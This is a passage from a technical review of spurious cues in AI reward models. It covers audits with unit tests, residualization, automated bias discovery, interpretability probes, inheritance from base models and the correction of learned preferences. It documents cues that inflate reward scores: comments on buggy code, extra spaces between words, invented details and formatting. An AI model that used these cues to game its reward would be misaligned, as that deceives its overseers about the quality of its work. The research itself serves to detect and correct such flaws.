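or about 58% to 72%. The interval excludes 50%, so the cue affects the score. It doesn't follow that the model gives the cue too much weight, because 50% is the right baseline only if people are indifferent to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compare a model's rate with the rate at which people choose the same kind of version. By the 50% standard, the reward models' strong preference for lists would count as a severe bias, but people shared it. Conversely, a model at 50% undervalues a cue that people prefer 80% of the time.

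If people favour the cue in 55% of 200 separate pairs, the model's excess is 10 percentage points. Both rates are now uncertain, and the interval for their difference is

$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{200} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200}} \approx 0.10 \pm 0.096$$

or about 0 to 20 points. The evidence that the model overweights the cue is much weaker than the comparison with 50% suggested.

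The comparison is more precise if people and the model judge the same 200 pairs. Only the pairs on which they disagree then count towards the excess. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only the model favours the cue, $c$ the number in which only people do, and $n$ the total number of pairs. The excess is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is $\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}\,/\,n$.

| Pairs with disagreement | Only the model favours the cue | Only people favour the cue | 95% interval for the excess |
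|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 4 to 16 points |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 1 to 19 points |
| about 97 | 58 or 59 | 38 or 39 | 0 to 20 points |

If the two sets of choices were unrelated, one would expect the bottom row, where shared pairs add no precision. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a conflict rate of 39.4%, close to the middle row, so the gain in practice may be modest. Shared pairs also help regardless of agreement, because a clumsy rewrite that makes the text worse affects both rates, whereas with separate pairs it could distort only one.

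Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs per cue, which leaves a margin of error of about 10 points around a human rate near 50%. A difference of a few points between a model and people could therefore be due to chance.

Even on shared pairs, a win rate ignores the size of the score difference, so it can make a correct bonus look too large. For a Bradley–Terry model, it is better to convert each score difference into a probability with the logistic function and average the probabilities. If people choose the response with the cue 55% of the time, the average should also be 55%. When the two responses are identical apart from the cue, this means a bonus of 0.20 points.

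### When unit tests fix the quality

Human votes are expensive, and annotators disagree. For program code, automatic tests can check at least one aspect of quality, correctness. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, started from 353 short Python problems in the MBPP benchmark, each with a correct solution. They made a buggy version of each solution by changing one small thing, such as raising a number to the fourth power instead of the third, and kept it only if it failed the problem's tests. Then they added comments and a docstring (a description at the top of a function) to both versions and reran the tests to confirm that the results were the same. This gave four solutions per problem, which differed only in correctness and commenting.

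They scored the solutions with two sizes of an openly available OpenAssistant reward model, and repeated the test with the smaller one on 146 problems from HumanEval, another benchmark.

| Reward model and problems | Terse correct beats commented buggy | Commented correct beats terse buggy |
|---|---|---|
| smaller model, MBPP | 50.7% | 61.5% |
| larger model, MBPP | 68.3% | 46.2% |
| smaller model, HumanEval | 1.4% | 98.0% |

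If comments had no effect, the two percentages in each row would be about equal. The average scores explain the first row. Among terse solutions, correct ones scored 0.158 points higher than buggy ones. Adding comments to a buggy solution raised its score by 0.154 points, so commented buggy solutions scored almost the same as terse correct ones. On HumanEval, comments added 1.24 points and correctness only 0.04.

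The larger model penalised comments. It is the same DeBERTa model that Fein and colleagues found to reward verbose solutions to arithmetic problems, so a preference for length in one kind of text doesn't carry over to another. The effect also varied with the type of comment, even for one model and one set of problems. The smaller model rewarded the docstring with its accompanying comments by 0.083 points on correct code but penalised a single bare comment line by 0.227. A second template, with a different docstring but about the same number of characters, lowered the score by 0.159.

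This audit's strength is that tests, rather than people or another language model, determined which solution was better. But it measures only whether a solution passes those tests. Comments help human readers, so a reward model could reasonably give them some credit among equally correct solutions. It is harder to defend a model that can't tell a working program from a broken one once the broken one has comments.

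### Subtracting the predictable part

Another approach leaves the responses alone and corrects the scores. *Residualization* predicts the score from surface features and subtracts the prediction:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - \hat g(\text{surface features})$$

Weon and Kang used nine features of the code, including its length, the number of comments and whether it had a docstring. They divided the problems into five groups and predicted the scores in each group with a regression fitted to the other four, so no score influenced its own prediction.

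For the smaller model on MBPP, the adjustment reduced the effect of comments by about 0.12 points on both correct and buggy code. The remaining effects were small enough to be due to chance. The model now ranked terse correct code above commented buggy code 58.6% of the time and commented correct code above terse buggy code 55.0% of the time. The advantage of correct code changed by less than 0.01. This follows from the test's design, because comments were equally common in correct and buggy code, so subtracting their effect could hardly change that advantage.

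Outside such a design, residualization can do harm. Suppose that a score is $s = \gamma q + \beta a + \varepsilon$, where $q$ is quality, $a$ is the cue, both have a variance of 1, their correlation is $\rho$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A regression of the score on the cue predicts $(\gamma\rho + \beta)\,a$, and subtracting this leaves

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = \gamma\,(q - \rho a) + \varepsilon$$

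The adjusted score has no correlation with the cue, whatever the value of $\rho$. But the subtraction also removes the part of quality that correlates with the cue. For example, if the score has no bias ($\beta = 0$), $\gamma = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and the noise variance is 0.25, the adjustment lowers the score's correlation with quality from 0.89 to 0.46. An auditor who checked only whether the cue still predicted the score would conclude that the adjustment had worked.

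The same trade-off appears in real data. Weon and Kang adjusted the scores of a model that picks out the sentence containing the answer to a question. The adjustment raised the chance that a correct sentence outscored an incorrect one from 70.6% to 88.2% on examples where surface features pointed to the wrong label, but lowered it from 93.2% to 83.6% over all examples.

The correction also depends on which features one measures. Correcting the smaller reward model for length alone raised the docstring effect on correct code from 0.083 to 0.620 points, because the correction applied the same slope to comments the model rewarded and comments it penalised. The nine-feature correction also failed on other styles of comment. It changed the second template's effect from −0.159 to +0.195 and raised the penalty for a third style from 0.340 to 0.695. Residualization is useful for diagnosing how much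 of a score the surface features predict, but one needs separate evidence about quality to show that the adjusted score measures it better.

### Finding cues nobody listed

All of these tests require someone to think of a cue first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, automated that step. A language model reads several responses to a prompt along with their scores and proposes attributes that the higher-scoring ones share. Another model rewrites responses with and without each attribute. The search keeps the attributes that raise the reward model's score most and that a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favors least. A language model then generates variations on those attributes, and the process repeats.

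A search through hundreds of candidate attributes will turn up some that look good by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the shortlisted attributes on new prompts, using three rewriting models from different companies, and then retested those that remained on another set of prompts. For a second-generation Skywork reward model, 17 attributes reached this last test. The reward model significantly favoured ten of them that the judge significantly disfavoured.

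The strangest discovery was that extra spaces between words raised the reward model's score by 0.91 points, although the judge preferred the version with extra spacing in only 22% of pairs. A human auditor probably wouldn't have thought to test this cue. The search began with spelling mistakes because one sampled response contained a typo. Spelling mistakes lowered the score, and repeated words lowered it more, but the next variation was extra spacing, which raised it. The effect appeared for most conversational topics, but not all.

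Another finding needed human interpretation. On questions about made-up events, the search suggested that the model gave higher scores to short quotations attributed to officials. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested invented details in general. These details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs.

To see what the search might miss, they added random noise and a bonus for a known cue, such as opening with "Sure", to an ordinary reward model's scores. The first step could identify the cue even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. It did so less often when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled responses had the cue, because there was little to compare. The search also excludes some biases by definition, since it counts an attribute as a bias only if the judge disfavors it. A cue that people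 moderately prefer but the reward model rewards far too much would not qualify. Neither would flattery, if the judge favors it as other language-model judges have.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to explain why one response scored higher than another. To check an explanation, they added the supposed cue to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed only if adding the cue raised the score and removing it lowered the score. Requiring both results guards against the rewriting errors that RATE cancels, because a rewriter that improves every text it edits would pass the first test but tend to fail the second. They used the explanations that passed as training examples for the model.

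On new pairs scored by FsfairX, 48.4% of the trained explainer's proposals passed, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, 25% would pass. The explainer is therefore informative, but more than half of its proposals fail. For another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues extracted six suspicious habits, including padding, polished wording, and precise statements of uncertainty, such as a confidence range of 80–90%. They did not ask people how much they liked each of these, so the six are only suspected to be superficial cues.

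*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from the data instead of the scores. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write possible cues as small programs that return true or false for any text. They keep a cue if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in another, then edit it out of examples to see whether a trained classifier changes its prediction.

The last step often overturned the results of the first two. In one dataset of sentence pairs, a combination of words such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second multiplied the odds of the label "contradiction" by ten, but neither of the two classifiers tested relied on it. For film reviews, the method found cues that strongly predicted positive or negative sentiment, but none of the 13 that could be tested by editing had a significant effect on the classifier. This may be partly because the edits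 preserved the sentiment, which other words still conveyed.

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery stage to the preference data in RewardBench 2. In its safety section, an apologetic refusal multiplied the odds of one label by 161. They didn't test any reward model on these cues, so the result can't show that a model has learned this contingency in the benchmark.

### Looking inside the network

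One can also detect a cue from a reward model's internal representations. Fein and colleagues averaged the network's last internal representation over verbose solutions and subtracted the average over concise ones. They scaled the resulting direction to length 1 to get a *probe* $p$. A response's position along $p$ indicates how verbose the response is.

Whether the score uses this direction is a separate question. If the final layer computes the score as $w \cdot h + b$ from the representation $h$, removing the direction from $h$ changes the score to

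$$w\cdot h + b - (w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

A probe could identify every verbose answer even if $w \cdot p$ were zero, in which case the direction it found would not affect the score. When Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length and hedging, the scores changed as expected, so the scores depended on those directions. Removing a single direction had much less effect for agreement with the user and for resemblance to one language model's style. The scores could still depend on these two cues, since a network can represent a cue in a more complicated way than as a single direction.

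Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared observation with intervention across whole networks. These models are transformers, so their score can be written exactly as a sum of direct contributions from their parts. Nadaf ranked the parts by these contributions and also measured how much the score moved when a part's activity on the preferred response was replaced with its activity on the other response. Over about 695 preference pairs, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. The parts that seemed to contribute most were not the ones whose replacement moved the score most. A part can act through later layers without contributing directly, and other parts can compensate when one changes.

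A reward model can register a cue many layers before the cue affects the score. *Sparse autoencoders* break a network's activity down into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once and many have a recognisable meaning. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used them to find the features that respond to Markdown, the markup for bold text, headings and lists, by comparing 500 formatted responses with plain copies of the same text. One feature reacted to the asterisks around bold text. In reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B, most of the strongest candidates were in layers 1 to 3 of 32, although the search covered only the first ten layers because the autoencoders described the later ones badly. In the Skywork model that Nadaf examined, by contrast, the score difference between two responses typically reached half its final size only about nine tenths of the way through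 the network.

Sun and colleagues then switched off the ten strongest formatting features in each of six reward models. On RM-Bench, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points where the worse response had more formatting and fell by 5.1 points where the better response had more. With equal formatting, it changed by only about one point. One would expect this pattern if the scores had depended on those features. The autoencoder itself may account for part of the change, since passing a layer's activity through it shifted scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points even with every feature left on.

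Because the six models share a base model, Sun and colleagues could also take the features they had found in a Skywork model and switch them off in the other five. In a reward model from the Tulu family, this raised accuracy from 33.9% to 62.3% on pairs where the worse response had more formatting and lowered it from 91.9% to 54.2% on pairs where the better one did. In another model, built directly on the base version of Llama, accuracy rose only from 51.0% to 52.3% on the first kind of pair and fell from 85.5% to 72.4% on the second. Both networks contained the same features, but the Tulu model's score depended on them much more.

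## How can one tell whether pairing in training produced the response?

A reward model that gives formatted answers higher scores may not have learned to do so from its preference pairs. Pavlov could be fairly sure that his dogs had learned to respond to the metronome in his laboratory, because its sound had no earlier connection with eating. A reward model starts as a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may have favoured formatting before it was trained on any preference pairs.

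### Other explanations for a preference

Suppose that lists raise a reward model's score. If lists were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, the preference pairs may be responsible. But pairing in preference training isn't the cause if the model inherited the preference from the language model it is built on, or if the test responses are so unlike the training data that their scores only reflect how the model happens to extrapolate.

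Annotators may also like lists, or lists may carry useful information, for example because people who know a subject well tend to organise their answers. Neither explanation rules out pairing, because both explain why lists were more common in chosen responses, and the reward model still learns about lists from that difference. Pavlov's metronome also carried useful information, since food did follow it. The two explanations matter mainly for deciding whether the cue is spurious.

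### What a reward model inherits

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model built on Gemma scored about 256,000 answers, and each one built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Gemma scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama 3 scored variants of "freedom" highest.

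Common words also tended to score higher. After controlling for how positive or negative each word was, Christian and colleagues found a significant effect of word frequency in five of the ten models. When they changed "greatest" to "worst", they found it in eight. They compare this to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things they have encountered often, and suspect that information about word frequency carries over from the base models into the reward.

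The evidence for inheritance across all ten models was weaker. On its own, the base model was significantly associated with how similarly two reward models ranked the tokens. When the analysis also included the models' positions on a benchmark leaderboard, the base model's contribution was small and did not reach the usual threshold for significance.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, directly tested whether reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on, using words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". Existing reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the relationship words lower. The probabilities that the underlying language models gave these words differed in the same way,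 even in versions trained only to predict text.

The researchers then trained their own reward models, built on Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Even with that many, a reward model built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two.

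The update rule suggests why such preferences last, and why inheritance should matter more for rare cues. Few preference pairs set "love" against "freedom", so training hardly changes how the model ranks them. Length, however, differs in almost every pair, so preference training should soon override any length preference inherited from the base model.

Inheritance from the base model may matter for bold text. The same paper scored each token by $\tfrac12(p+q)(\ln q-\ln p)$, where $p$ is the probability that a small Gemma model gives the token as an answer to the "greatest thing" question and $q$ is the probability for a small Llama model. The double asterisk that opens bold text scored lowest of more than 85,000 tokens, below even "Love", so Gemma was much more likely than Llama to start its answer in bold. This shows that base models can differ in formatting before reward-model training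 begins, though not that reward models inherit a preference for bold.

A response that a reward model inherits can still come from pairing in earlier training. The two models in this comparison were chat versions, which their developers had already trained on human preferences, and a reward model built on such a model can inherit the effects of those preference pairs. For the achievement and relationship words, the results from the earlier versions rule out those pairs as the only source.

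### What the labels contribute

A labeller's taste can enter the data even when the instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model labelled preferences under written principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model fitted to its labels gave sycophancy a positive weight. The labels are the likely source, although sycophantic responses may also have been preferred for other reasons.

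*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues in general terms that a reward model's response comes from the labels. It analyses the best possible reward function for known choice probabilities, with unlimited data and no limit on what the function can represent. Under these conditions, any systematic tilt in the reward is a "statistical footprint" of the feedback. But assuming unlimited data excludes the rival explanations, because nothing inherited from the base model would survive and no response would be unlike the training data.

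A reward model can also learn a preference from labels that the labeller doesn't share, as when Hahm and colleagues' model favoured a keyword that its labeller mildly disfavoured. Christian and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the term "Black people". It ranked about 200th among more than 7,000 items on a website where people compare things and concepts in pairs, but near 6,600th in the reward models' average ranking. The researchers suggest that words for identity groups often occur in responses that were rejected for being offensive. If so, the words have a negative contingency with the chosen label, and the models learned to penalise them. However, the researchers didn't count these words in the training data, and the website's users may differ from the annotators who labelled it.

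In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state that one can infer causes from preference labels alone only if every combination of the relevant features occurs in the data. If complete answers are almost never concise, for example, it is hard to separate the effect of completeness from that of length. Liu and colleagues, who planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", proved that the effects of a cue and of quality cannot be separated when the two correlate perfectly.

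Nothing may also influence both the responses people see and the ones they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this condition fails easily when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for instance, ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and prefer such answers. A reward model trained on these data could learn that people in general like jargon. The pairing of jargon with preference would then cause the model to score jargon higher, but that pairing reflects who asked the questions.

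### Responses unlike the training data

A response can also get a high score even if nothing like it appeared in training. Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for short sequences of tokens with very high scores, and many of the results were ungrammatical or contained emojis. The training method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searches for responses that outscore ordinary ones even though an uncertainty measure marks them as unfamiliar and probably bad. Adding about 1,000 of them to the training data as rejected responses, and repeating the process once, was enough to make the same search fail.

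Extrapolation could plausibly explain some of the stranger cues, such as the extra spaces between words that raised the scores a Skywork model gave. A useful first check is to count how often the cue differs between the two responses in the training pairs. If it never does, direct pairing can't be the cause, though the model may have generalised from a related cue.

### Comparing pairs in and out of training

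In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) asked what a reward model learns from the particular preference pairs it is trained on. They used two public datasets in which people talked with chatbots and judged the answers. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, with first answers from 21 language models. The part of COMMUNITY that they used has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users in India and the United States, with all answers from one model.

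For each dataset, they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on each. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn the user's tastes from one pair and apply them to another that was held out. For each pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the user's actual choice, once over the 20 models trained on the pair and once over the other five. The difference between the two averages is the pair's *counterfactual memorization*.

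They then described each response by 84 features, including its length, politeness and compliance with the request. They trained a small network to predict the averages from the differences in these features and the datasets' own records. On new pairs, the network explained 56% of the variation in the first average for PRISM and 63% for COMMUNITY. For pairs outside the training data, it explained 52% and 38%. Finally, they estimated how much each feature contributed to these predictions.

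In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which language models wrote the two responses. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, mostly those that people also liked. When a user chose a less popular model's response, the reward models often got the pair wrong if they hadn't trained on it, and did much better if they had. In COMMUNITY, where one model wrote all the responses, the reward models did badly on new pairs from users with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, which suggests that the reward models had memorized something about how the researchers collected the data.

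The results for length and compliance were different. On new pairs, the reward models relied heavily on the rule that the longer or more complex answer is preferred. They did well on pairs that fit this rule and badly on exceptions, apart from those they had seen and memorized. In PRISM, the most memorized pairs included some whose chosen answer was a single word. The models also favoured answers that complied with the request and had to memorize cases in which the user preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization.

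They also found that the models memorized easy pairs, in which the user strongly preferred one answer, more than difficult ones. For PRISM, this is partly because the training loss took the strength of the preference into account. The finding for COMMUNITY is more informative, because the loss there did not.

The models also trained for longer than usual, making three passes over the data. Their accuracy on new pairs peaked after the first pass and then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY, so ordinary reward models probably memorize less. A smaller run with a model three times the size gave similar results.

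Because each pair was in some training sets and not in others, the study gives good evidence that training on a pair changes how a model scores it. The study doesn't show where the preference for length came from, because all 25 models learned from nearly the same contingency. Leaving out a fifth of the users hardly changes how often the longer response wins in the rest of the data.

A preference inherited from the base model could produce the same pattern. For example, a base model with a fixed bonus for length might give the right answer a probability of 0.7 when the longer response won and 0.3 when it lost. If training on a pair raises either probability to 0.9, memorization is 0.2 for pairs that follow the rule and 0.6 for exceptions. These invented figures match the pattern that Verhoeven and colleagues found, even though the bonus did not come from the preference pairs.

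The result for the 21 language models is better evidence for pairing, since the reward models' favourites matched people's. But a popular model's style may accompany better answers, in which case it is useful information and not merely a shortcut. Users also wrote nearly all the prompts, so the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe could affect both datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues say their feature results are associations rather than causal estimates.

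A modified version could test the source of the length preference by replacing the per-user subsets with ones in which the longer response wins 70%, 50% or 30% of the time. If pairing is responsible, the models' preference for length on new pairs should follow these rates.

### Tracing a score to training pairs

*Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining it. For a quantity $f$ that depends on the model's weights $\theta$, the influence of pair $i$ is

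$$I_f(i) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on that pair and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The gradient of $\ell_i$ gives the direction in which the pair pushes the weights, $H^{-1}$ accounts for how strongly the other pairs resist, and the gradient of $f$ converts the resulting shift into a change in $f$.

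Suppose a reward model is trained on 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, where exactly one response in each pair has a list and the one with the list wins 650 times. The list's weight settles at 0.62. Removing one pair that the list won lowers the weight by about 0.0015, and removing one that it lost raises the weight by about 0.0029. Over all 1,000 pairs these influences sum to zero, as they must when training has reached its optimum. Influence can therefore show which pairs push a cue's weight up or down, but adding up the influences doesn't show how much of the weight came from pairing.

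The estimate also holds only for small changes. Removing all 350 losses would make the weight grow without limit, because the list would then win every time, but the estimate predicts a rise of about 1.0.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the method to a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 preference pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and changed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer response. Then they estimated how much each pair increased the model's loss on a separate set of 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was helpful and concise.

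A changed pair had a higher influence than an unchanged one about 80% of the time. For labels changed to favour sycophancy, the figure was 71%. Measures based on the model's uncertainty or on the distance between examples reached about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The 80% fell to 62% when the researchers took the test set from a different dataset.

They also ranked the unaltered pairs in the same way. People judged 47 of the top 100 to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs. Reversing the labels of high-influence pairs and retraining improved accuracy on the concise test set. Retraining is more direct evidence than the influence estimates because it changes the pairing itself, though the researchers had selected those pairs using the same test set.

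To study a single cue, one could let $f$ be the average difference in score between responses with the cue and counterfactual versions without it. If preference training taught the model to favour lists, the training pairs with high positive influence on $f$ should mostly be ones in which only the chosen response has a list. If the preference came from the base model, there should be no such pattern. One could then check the influence estimate by retraining without the most influential pairs.

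### A proposed experiment

Animal researchers test whether learning explains a response by giving matched groups different arrangements of signal and outcome. The design proposed below applies the same method to a reward model.

The cue is an arbitrary marker, such as a short nonsense code at the end of a response. A program adds it, so the rest of the response stays the same. Each pair contains a response that answers the prompt and one that answers a different prompt, so the difference in quality is easy to learn.

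Training has two stages. The marker never appears in the first. Groups (a), (b) and (c) get random labels in this stage, so they see as much text as group (d) but learn nothing about quality. In group (d), the label favours the better response 90% of the time, and training continues until the model predicts that rate. In the second stage, the label favours the better response 90% of the time in every group, and only the position of the marker varies:

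- (a) on the better response, and therefore on the chosen one 90% of the time
- (b) on one of the two responses, chosen by a coin flip
- (c) on both responses
- (d) on the better response, as in (a)

Researchers measure the marker's effect between the stages and again at the end. Each time, they add the marker to one of two identical copies of a response to a new prompt and record the difference in score. The first measurement shows any preference that came from the base model. Group (d) gives the most useful baseline because its scores already reflect quality at that point. The 57.5% win rate for bold in a model whose preference data contained no bold was a baseline of this kind.

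The table gives the change that each explanation predicts between the two measurements. The figures for pairing come from the linear update rule, assuming the marker is as easy to learn as quality. Taste can affect the labels only if annotators see the marked responses and label them afresh, because labels fixed before the marker is added can't reflect any liking for it. The table also shows what taste adds to the effect of pairing if annotators value the marker at $\tau$ points.

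| Group | Pairing | Pretraining | Annotators' taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) mostly on chosen responses | rises by 1.1 points | no rise | adds $\tau/2$ |
| (b) equally on chosen and rejected | no change | any inherited preference fades | adds $\tau$ |
| (c) on both responses | no change | no change | adds nothing |
| (d) as in (a), after quality | no change | no rise | adds $\tau/2$ |

In group (a), the marker and quality must together supply 2.2 points to predict a rate of 90%. Each supplies half, unless the marker is easier to learn than quality, in which case it supplies more. In group (d), quality already supplies all 2.2 points, so the marker is blocked. This holds only if the model learned quality thoroughly in the first stage and the second stage contains no unmarked pairs in groups (a) and (d).

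Comparing groups (b) and (c) can reveal an inherited preference. Training should reduce the preference in (b), where the labels don't favor the marker, but leave it in place in (c), where the marker cancels out of every update.

To separate the effect of the number of pairings from that of contingency, one would train group (a) on only 500 pairs in the second stage and group (b) on 3,600. The marker would then appear on about 450 chosen responses in (a) and 1,800 in (b). Group (b) should end with the stronger preference for the marker if the number of pairings determines its strength, and group (a) should if contingency does, as it did for Rescorla's rats.

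Each group needs several training runs with different random seeds, because testing one model on more prompts doesn't show how much another run would differ. If the marker's effect varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, ten runs per group give a margin of error of about 0.26 points for the difference between two groups, which is small enough to distinguish 1.1 points from zero. Testing a second marker that was absent from training would show whether the model had learned to give higher scores to this particular code or to any added text.

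An effect in group (a) but not in (b) or (c) would show that pairing can produce a preference, but not that it produced the preference for lists in any existing reward model. To test that, one would retrain the model from the same base on its original data, adjusted so that lists win and lose equally often among responses of similar quality, and measure how much of the bonus disappears.

### The nearest existing tests

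A limited search found no blocking or random-pairing test on a reward model. Yang and colleagues came closest to the proposed design, with an agent that learned to use web search. They varied the cue's reliability and tested the agent both before training and after training without a cue. They also exchanged the cues, which included the header of a programming notebook and a line that imitated a reference to a web index. The table shows how many percentage points higher the agent's search rate was with the cue present on mathematics problems, where searching doesn't help.

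| Training | Cue in the test | Advanced problems | Grade-school problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | web-index line | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| no cue | web-index line | −0.3 | 1.4 |
| web-index line on factual questions | web-index line | 19.9 | 39.2 |
| notebook header on factual questions | notebook header | 3.5 | 0.5 |

The web-index line had almost no effect until training paired it with questions that called for search, so the base model's knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. But the notebook header had the same contingency with those questions and barely increased searching. Evidently the web-index line was easier to associate with search because of its meaning, which the agent could only have learned earlier. Pretraining and pairing can work together, which is a good reason to use a meaningless marker.

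The nearest result on blocking comes from *Attention as Conditioning* (2025), which studied linear transformers, networks that store associations in a matrix. It measured blocking as the proportion by which earlier training with one cue reduces the response to a second. If the network adds an association to the matrix whenever two things occur together, blocking is zero. Under an error-correcting rule with learning rate $\alpha$, blocking after $n$ trials with the first cue is $1-(1-\alpha)^n$. After eight trials, this is 0.57 at a learning rate of 0.1 and more than 0.99 at 0.5. The measured values agreed with the theory to within one part in ten million.

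The cues in that study were independent by construction. A reward model represents the marker and quality in the same deep network, whose internal features change during training, so blocking could be much weaker even though the loss corrects errors.

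## Can a learned cue be removed, and does it come back?

Pavlov's dog almost stopped salivating when the metronome sounded repeatedly without food, but 23 minutes later the response had partly returned. Similarly, when a developer tries to remove a reward model's excessive preference for lists, the preference may disappear from one test but remain elsewhere, or the policy may learn another way to raise its score.

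### What extinction leaves behind

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extinction is learning in reverse. On a trial without the outcome, the target is zero, so the error is negative and the signal's strength falls toward zero. Once the strength reaches zero, the animal should be no different from one that never learned about the signal.

The American psychologist Mark Bouton collected much of the evidence against this. In 1979 he and Robert Bolles taught rats to fear a signal for shock in one chamber, then presented the signal without shock in another chamber until the fear had faded. When they put the rats back in the first chamber, the signal frightened them again, although they had received no further shocks. Psychologists know several such effects:

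| Effect | What happens after extinction |
|---|---|
| spontaneous recovery | time passes, and the response partly returns |
| renewal | the animal leaves the place where extinction happened, and the response returns |
| reinstatement | the outcome occurs a few times without the signal, and the response to the signal returns |
| rapid reacquisition | signal and outcome occur together again, and the response often returns faster than it first developed |

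Bouton concluded that extinction leaves much of the original association intact and adds a second one, that the signal means no shock in this place. The signal becomes ambiguous, and the surroundings determine which meaning applies. He treated the passage of time as another change of surroundings. A change of chamber usually weakens extinction more than it weakens the original fear, so the second association seems to depend more on where the animal learned it.

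A linear reward model can't store two such associations, because it has only one weight for each cue, and a weight that has returned to zero keeps no trace of its earlier value. A deep network could learn to ignore lists in answers to mathematics questions but still prefer them in conversation. Time alone can't bring a preference back, because the weights of a finished reward model don't change. So the counterparts worth testing are a change in the type of prompt and a further round of training.

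### Losing pairs and tied pairs

Developers can counter a cue by adding preference pairs in which the response with the cue always loses. They can also add pairs of equally good responses in which the one with the cue wins half the time. Suppose again that the response with a list wins 65% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses, which gives lists a weight of 0.62. The table shows the final weight as added pairs make up a larger share of the comparisons in which only one response has a list.

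| Share of added pairs | The list always loses in added pairs | The list wins half of the added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 23% | 0 | 0.47 |
| 50% | −0.73 | 0.30 |
| 75% | −1.64 | 0.15 |

Pairs in which the response with the cue is always rejected resemble extinction, because the cue now appears without the "chosen" label, as an animal's signal appears without food. But an animal's extinction stops when the signal predicts nothing, whereas the reward model's weight on the cue keeps falling below zero and becomes a penalty, because a rejected label is evidence against the cue and not just the absence of a reward. Pairs with random labels make the cue uninformative, like the tone in Rescorla's random-shock group. They pull the weight toward zero but never past it, and never quite remove it while the original pairs remain in the training data.

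### Rejecting the cue

To correct the four reward models they had tested, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained them further, one cue at a time, on pairs in which the rejected response had the cue and the chosen one did not. They made these pairs from Skywork training pairs in which neither response had the cue, using GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected response to add it. They mixed in ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from the old.

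On average, the models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often models and people favoured the version with the cue fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed.

| Cue | Change in conflict with the human majority (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| vagueness | −22.8 |
| jargon | −17.1 |
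| length | −3.4 |
| flattery | +3.8 |
| list structure | +4.7 |

The method helped most with the two cues that the models had clearly overvalued. It made the models worse on lists, which they had favoured about as often as people did, and on flattery, which they had favoured slightly less often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection. It follows from the update rule, because the new pairs lower a cue's weight whether or not that weight was too high. A developer should therefore compare the model with people before using the pairs.

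The reward model also learns less about the cue from these pairs than one would expect from their number, because the response with the cue is usually the worse one. If the chosen response leads by 2 points on quality and a list adds 0.62 to the rejected response's score, the error is 0.20. If the two responses were equal in quality, the error would be 0.65. The difference in quality partly blocks learning about the cue, this time to the developer's disadvantage.

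### Why ties affect only the cue

Moya and colleagues, who explain spurious weights in terms of average feature differences, proposed the randomly labeled pairs, which they call *ties*. The two responses in a tie are equally good but differ in their spurious features.

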